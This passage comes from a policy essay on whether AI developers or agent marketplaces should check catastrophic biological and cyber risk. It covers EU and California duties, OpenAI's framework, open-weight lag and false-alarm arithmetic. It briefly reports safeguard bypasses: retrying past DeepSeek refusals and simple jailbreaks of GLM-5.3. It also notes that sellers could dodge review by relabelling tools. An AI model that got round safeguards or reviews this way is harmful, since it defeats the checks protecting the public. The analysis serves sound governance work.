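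After release, the developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has "materially undermined" the justification. The Code's examples include "access to additional tools" and material changes in the model's use or its integration into AI systems. The developer then carries out a full risk assessment, reusing any earlier work that is still valid.

The developer's justification depends on an estimate of *c* from the literature-server example, which is what a person can achieve with the model and the tools the testers chose. The developer adds a safety margin for abilities the tests may have missed. The firm's nine ordinary tools probably wouldn't change this estimate. If the testers never connected the model to laboratory equipment, the tenth tool could push the real *c* beyond the estimate and its margin. OpenAI's published tests for Critical biological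 capability in Astra all concerned prediction and design, so a widely used laboratory agent built on Astra would be a fair reason to revisit the justification.

The Code doesn't define "materially" in numbers. It lists the number of users among the possible sources of systemic risk, so a developer might disregard an agent with a dozen customers, even though one malicious customer could be enough for a biological attack.

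The deadline for updating the report depends on who makes the change. A developer that deliberately changes its own model in a way that requires an update must finish the assessment before offering the changed version. If a third party's listing creates the need for an update, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of it. The stricter rule would apply to OpenAI's always-on agents, dots, if their tools materially changed what Astra could do. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI updated its report, because the full version goes to the AI Office and companies publish at most a summary.

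SB 53 does not similarly require developers to update an assessment because of another firm's tools. A developer publishes a transparency report when it releases a new or "substantially modified" model, and large developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide what is substantial. The other firm's tools don't modify the model itself.

California's definition of harm does include harm from a model combined with other software, unless the model did not materially contribute. If the model designed the protocol that the laboratory carried out, its contribution would probably be material, but if it only forwarded a protocol that the customer had already written, the harm might not count.

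### How OpenAI carries out the duty

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the public summary of the framework that the Code requires. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible for compliance in the EU, and a separate US company is responsible in California.

OpenAI repeats the general duty to update a Model Report when something materially undermines the justification, but its examples are narrower than the Code's. The Code covers integrations "into AI systems", whoever builds them, while OpenAI mentions only integrations "into OpenAI's systems" that materially increase risk. A plugin in the ChatGPT directory could fit that description. The firm's agent fits less easily, because it runs in the firm's own software and reaches customers through another company's marketplace. OpenAI also lists only further training, and not additional tools, as a way for capabilities to change.

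The routine review differs too. Signatories must give the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions. One exception applies if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. "Affordances" are features of a model's situation that affect what it can do, including its access to tools. OpenAI's version of this exception mentions only capabilities. If people connected an unchanged model to hundreds of new laboratory tools, the Code's exception would presumably not apply, but OpenAI could read its own version to mean that no update is needed.

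These differences may matter less in practice than on paper. OpenAI's examples are not exhaustive, and the AI Office receives the unredacted framework, which may follow the Code more closely. OpenAI also says it may run lighter tests when it has reason to believe that a model's risk has materially changed. Changes in outside tools could prompt these tests, but OpenAI doesn't commit to running them when the tools change or at fixed intervals.

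### How a developer would learn of the listing

All of these duties depend heavily on what the developer knows. The Code requires signatories to document how AI systems integrate their model, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware". Alone, this limit would give developers a reason to avoid finding out. The Code reduces that incentive by also requiring appropriate monitoring after release. Its suggested methods include collecting user feedback, watching software repositories and public forums, and analysing the model's inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy.

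A developer knows more than outsiders about the listings in its own directory. OpenAI already scans MCP servers, and it could use those scans to alert the staff who assess catastrophic risk to new laboratory connectors. Its published plugin rules and frameworks don't describe such an arrangement. The Code requires developers to monitor their models within the products they offer themselves, which should include ChatGPT with plugins attached.

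The developer can also learn about the firm's agent from its calls to the model, which normally include the names and descriptions of the agent's available tools. The developer could search these calls for tools that operate laboratory equipment and count how many customers use them, without reading the rest of the conversation. But a simple search would miss tools with vague descriptions, and some business customers have agreements that prevent developers from keeping their prompts. If the firm ran an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer would have to rely on public sources or on someone telling it.

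Incident reports come only after something has gone wrong. Signatories must tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. 高 reported that Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from "a corporate blog post". OpenAI disclosed its role within about two days of tracing the attack to its agents, so the complaint doesn't show that OpenAI missed the deadline.

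A developer could also ask its business customers which tools they connect to its model. The Code recognises agreements to share risk information with companies that build on a model, but doesn't require such agreements. A contract could require these companies to declare any tool that operates laboratory equipment before offering it to their own customers. The developer could then test the model with that tool before the agent reached a marketplace.

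## The argument over where catastrophic risk should be checked

Such a contract would leave the model's developer responsible for catastrophic risk and give the marketplace no new duties. Researchers disagree about whether checks centred on the model are enough. Most of their argument concerns models and finished products, so applying it to marketplaces takes some inference.

### One safeguard for every listing

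A safeguard on a model covers every listing connected to that model, including ones that sellers add later or users install by hand. A marketplace has to examine listings one at a time, and when it rejects a dangerous tool, the seller can still offer the tool elsewhere.

Most well-known agents also depend on models from very few developers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used general-purpose agents as of December 31, 2025. Nearly all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so evaluators could concentrate on a handful of models. If the three developers of those models maintain good safeguards, most of these agents benefit, whichever store sells them. But the index leaves out specialised agents, so it provides little evidence about the biology agents that would worry a reviewer most.

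The same index contains the best evidence that developers' checks don't reach far beyond their own products. Only four of the 30 agents had a system card about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that also develop the underlying model. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information on outside testing for 23. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* adds that 13 of the agents had "frontier levels" of autonomy, and only four of those had any published safety evaluation of the agent.

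These counts measure what companies disclose, so a company that tests thoroughly in private would look the same as one that doesn't test. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries and received substantive comments on only four agents.

Staufer and colleagues argue that safety-critical behaviour comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as its model, and that documents about the model alone may falsely reassure regulators and buyers. Safety engineers make this point more generally. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), prompts, retrieved documents and tool interfaces shape a model's behaviour so strongly that nobody can assess its safety apart from the surrounding system. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) cites the engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that claims about the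 safety of software are meaningless without its context. The paper also suggests that many safety-critical settings should avoid general-purpose AI altogether.

This objection is strong for accidents, since an error that is harmless in a travel-booking agent could be fatal in a hospital, but it is weaker for deliberate misuse. Capability thresholds describe what a determined person could achieve with the model, so a developer can allow for tools in advance by testing the model with very good ones, without knowing every product. The developer has to leave a wide margin, because some additions have raised test results so much. The need for context also doesn't make the marketplace the right assessor, because it doesn't know which hospital or laboratory will install the agent.

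### Expertise and incentives

A reviewer can't judge whether a virology tool would meaningfully help an attacker without knowing which steps attackers usually fail at. AI developers employ or hire people who know this, but they keep the details of their threat models secret because a list of those steps would also help attackers. Even if a developer shared the list with a marketplace, precise review criteria would reveal part of it, and vague criteria would leave honest sellers guessing why their tools had failed.

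*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives a reason not to leave checks for catastrophic risk to developers. A developer that builds the most powerful hacking system it can around its own model may discover a danger it cannot remove. It would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a model that attackers could use. "It is much better for them to not find out in the first place," Narayanan and Kapoor write. They want outside parties with better incentives to lead such testing.

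OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is some evidence against this prediction, since the company built demanding attack tests and announced that Astra had reached its Critical level. But OpenAI could respond to that result by restricting access to Astra's cyber abilities. A developer's incentive to ignore a danger is probably stronger when the danger comes from another company's listing, which the developer can't change. A marketplace that earns money from sales has a similar incentive, so this argument supports independent evaluators more than store reviewers.

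### What the model and the reviewer can see

Reviewers never see a tool in use, and Narayanan and Kapoor made a related complaint that models lack information about how their output will be used. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker's message lures the recipient to a malicious page. The message may be an ordinary note about a deadline, with a link. The harmful part is the linked page, which the model can't access, so it can't reliably refuse to write phishing emails without refusing to write all emails.

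They see the same pattern in biology, where most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are about synthetic biology in general. A model that could never help a bioterrorist would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. Anthropic's first biology filter for Fable 5 came close to doing that.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, where attackers use its output. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of malicious websites. For biological weapons, they stress the difficulty of obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading a pathogen. They make a few exceptions for content that is harmful in itself, such as sexual images of children, and they still see some value in training models to refuse.

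Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives little support to marketplace review. A reviewer who reads the description of an email tool has even less context than the model, which at least has the email itself. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a company hosting a closed model has an advantage, because it can look back over hundreds of queries from one account and judge them together. They consider this much easier than building safety into the model. They are therefore arguing against relying on the model's refusals, but not against monitoring by the developer, which is also part of the model layer.

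Later evidence has weakened their premise that the information needed to create pathogens was readily available on the internet. In AISI's virology trial, novices did much better with a frontier model than with the internet alone. Their point about laboratory work holds up better, because someone with a written protocol is still far from having a weapon.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that some interventions belong at the model and others at the system or the place of use, and that blanket statements either way don't help. This is sensible but leaves open which interventions go where. Narayanan and Kapoor's current position is similar. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favour a broad portfolio of defences that includes alignment but gives a central role to resilience, which they call the most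 neglected part.

### Open-weight models

Checks at the model layer work only while some company controls access to the model. That control ends when a developer publishes the weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that nobody can then apply monitoring, classifiers or account bans to every copy. Training a model to refuse still works to some extent, but a user with the weights can often undo it easily. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times.

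Other tests found similar weaknesses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass the safeguards of its successor, GLM-5.3, between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. They published the study for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI and SaferAI reported similar results.

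Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones depend on the subject and the method. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag from the first publicly available closed model to reach its overall score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, but under this method the gap grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

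Open models' lag behind closed ones looks longer in cybersecurity than in general capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates this result to October 16, 2026, and gives an average lag of four months in general capability for the first part of the year. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones, so public scores may understate the lag. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

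The lag between closed and open-weight models roughly measures how long safeguards on closed models can keep an ability from people who would misuse it. Astra was released in September 2026, so if the lag stayed at six to seven months, an open-weight model would match its cyber ability in March or April 2027. That is only an extrapolation, and AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat the largest recent jumps.

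AISI regards this interval as time for defenders to prepare, and they may need all of it. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users to build working attacks, for about $1,000 per release.

So the model layer has a gap, but a marketplace can close little of it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can usually also download a network scanner or a protein design program from a public repository, without visiting a marketplace. Banning agents that use open-weight models would also deprive customers of benefits such as running the models privately, as Hugging Face did to analyse the July attack.

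Marketplace checks could be more effective for listings that depend on something nobody can download, such as an automated laboratory, a DNA synthesis service or a design program that runs only on the seller's servers. The seller controls access to these regardless of which model the customer uses, and a marketplace can require the seller to exercise that control. Open-weight models are therefore a reason to check access to a small number of services rather than to test every listing.

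### Combinations of listings

Two listings that are harmless on their own may be dangerous together. For example, one tool might design a protein and another might order the DNA for it. Reviewers who each looked at only one tool would miss the danger.

The number of combinations rises quickly with the number of listings. A marketplace with 400 listings, for example, would have 79,800 pairs (400 × 399 ÷ 2). At the ReproBAIT study's average cost of about $13 to $31 per attempt, trying one task once with each pair would cost roughly $1.0 million to $2.5 million, before paying any experts. ClawHub's 10,700 skills would make over 57 million pairs.

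If 20 of the 400 listings concern biology or cybersecurity and the marketplace tests only pairs among those 20, it has 190 pairs to test, at a cost of about $2,400 to $5,900. But this leaves out the 7,600 pairs that combine one sensitive listing with an ordinary one. A general tool for running code could make a design program usable by a novice, so some of the skipped pairs may matter more than many of the 190.

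The developer of a closed model doesn't need to test all these pairs in advance. When a customer uses two listings in one task, both sets of calls pass through the model, so the developer can concentrate on combinations that people use. This advantage disappears if the customer divides the work among several models or accounts. A marketplace's records of which listings an account installed may then be useful, though installing two tools is weak evidence of a plan to combine them.

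### What a seller reveals

Marketplaces also learn things about sellers that a model's developer may never see. Suppose a marketplace rejects a tool for making respiratory viruses spread more easily, and a week later the seller resubmits the same server as a tool for "viral vector optimisation". The marketplace has both submissions, along with the seller's verified identity and other listings. The model's developer, if it is a different company, sees only calls to a tool with an innocent name.

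A careful attacker would never submit the first version. The seller's purpose also often matters less than the user's, because an honest company can sell a tool that a customer misuses. But a marketplace can easily keep rejected submissions and compare them with new ones, without measuring capabilities.

### False alarms

Even an accurate test would produce mostly false alarms if dangerous listings were very rare. In a second hypothetical example, one listing in 100,000 is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous listings and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Nobody has measured the true rates.

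Among 100,000 listings, the test would flag about 1,000 harmless ones and, on average, 0.9 dangerous ones. About one flag in 1,100 would be right. In general, if *p* is the share of listings that are dangerous, the share of correct flags is

0.9*p* ÷ (0.9*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*)).

The result improves sharply if the marketplace tests only biology and cyber listings, provided those include nearly all the dangerous ones. The table applies the same test to different groups. Its last row uses 0.16%, the rate of malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed.

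| Listings tested | Share with the harm in question | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 1,100 |
| Biology and cyber only, if they make up 5% of listings | 1 in 5,000 | About 1 in 57 |
| Biology and cyber only, if they make up 1% of listings | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 12 |
| All, tested for malware | About 1 in 625 | About 1 in 8 |

This helps explain why marketplaces screen everything for malware. Malware is common enough that an ordinary test produces a manageable number of false alarms, and a reviewer can often confirm the result by running the skill.

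The figures for biology and cyber listings are probably too favourable. Legitimate tools in these fields resemble dangerous ones more closely than a calendar tool does, so the test would make more mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 10% of harmless listings instead of 1%, the "1 in 12" figure would fall to about 1 in 112. A seller could also avoid the test by listing a tool in another category, such as data analysis.

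Testing can be worthwhile despite false alarms. If an expert needed one day to check each flag, finding one dangerous listing among the 100,000 would take about five years of work. That effort might be justified if it prevented an attack that could kill thousands, but not if the attacker could replace the rejected tool within a day. The availability of substitutes therefore matters at least as much as the test's accuracy. With either kind of test, a flag should lead to closer review rather than automatic rejection.

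### Proposals between the two layers

Marketplaces could take several measures short of testing capabilities themselves. Few people have proposed them specifically for agent marketplaces, though most have a precedent elsewhere.

The easiest option is to require sellers to name the underlying model. Staufer and colleagues come closest to proposing this. They call for companies to share more information and risk across the industry and suggest that voluntary reporting may not be enough, but they don't draft a rule for marketplaces. The requirement would add a few fields to a form and some work to keep them current. Nine of the 30 agents in the index let customers choose among several developers' models, so some sellers would have to list more than one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* notes that the model's owner may update it outside the seller's control,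 so the declaration could become outdated even if the seller changed nothing.

A name would let a marketplace separate agents that run under a developer's safeguards from agents that run without them, though a dishonest seller can give a false name and even a true one doesn't stop anyone from misusing an agent. Any more targeted review would first need to know which agents have these safeguards, so the measure is worth the small effort.

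A marketplace could also refer sensitive listings to the model's developer. Developers can run the combined tests recommended by the Frontier Model Forum only if they know which tools people use, and marketplace referrals are one way they could find out. Tenable's work with OpenAI on the Exchange Inspector shows that a registry and a developer can cooperate on reviews.

Referrals would take more resources, mainly experts' time. If 1% of listings are sensitive, as in the illustration, a marketplace with 10,000 listings would refer about 100. That seems feasible if the developer tests only the most worrying ones. Sellers might object to showing their products to a developer that competes with them. If an agent runs on an open-weight model, the model's developer may have no safeguards to adjust, so it might be better to refer the agent to a government body such as AISI.

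Referral is the most likely of these measures to reveal a listing that takes a model past a threshold. It would also help the developer meet its existing duties in Europe.

A marketplace could also verify the buyers of sensitive listings, as Carter and Butchello propose for users of biological AI tools. This would be less restrictive than Anthropic's refusal to list payment tools, and neither approach requires measuring uplift. The nearest precedents are for access to models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security exploits.

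Vetting users has limits, as Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 shows. In August 2026, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* described a programme that gave only selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments. After two weeks of safety evaluation with those partners, Z.ai released the weights to everyone, so the vetting no longer restricted access. Verifying buyers would likewise achieve little for a skill that one approved buyer can copy and post elsewhere. It could work well for a laboratory connector, because the seller can check each customer before the equipment runs.

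The burden would fall mostly on legitimate researchers, especially those outside well-known institutions. Marketplaces could reduce it by accepting verification that a scientist has already completed with a model's developer.

The idea of shared incident reports can be traced more clearly to Narayanan and Kapoor, who suggested in 2024 that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. This would cover a seller who runs an open-weight model on its own servers, where the original developer can't see how it is used. It would not cover a person who runs the model at home. Marketplaces could take part by reporting dangerous listings and the sellers behind them.

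Companies would have to protect customers' data in these reports, and their lawyers might worry about admitting fault. The reports would also often arrive after the harm. A shared list of stolen credentials might have helped OpenAI trace the July attack to its own agents sooner, but Hugging Face had already blocked them. Reports would do more to prevent harm when a banned seller moves to another marketplace, because the new marketplace would know to look closely at that seller.
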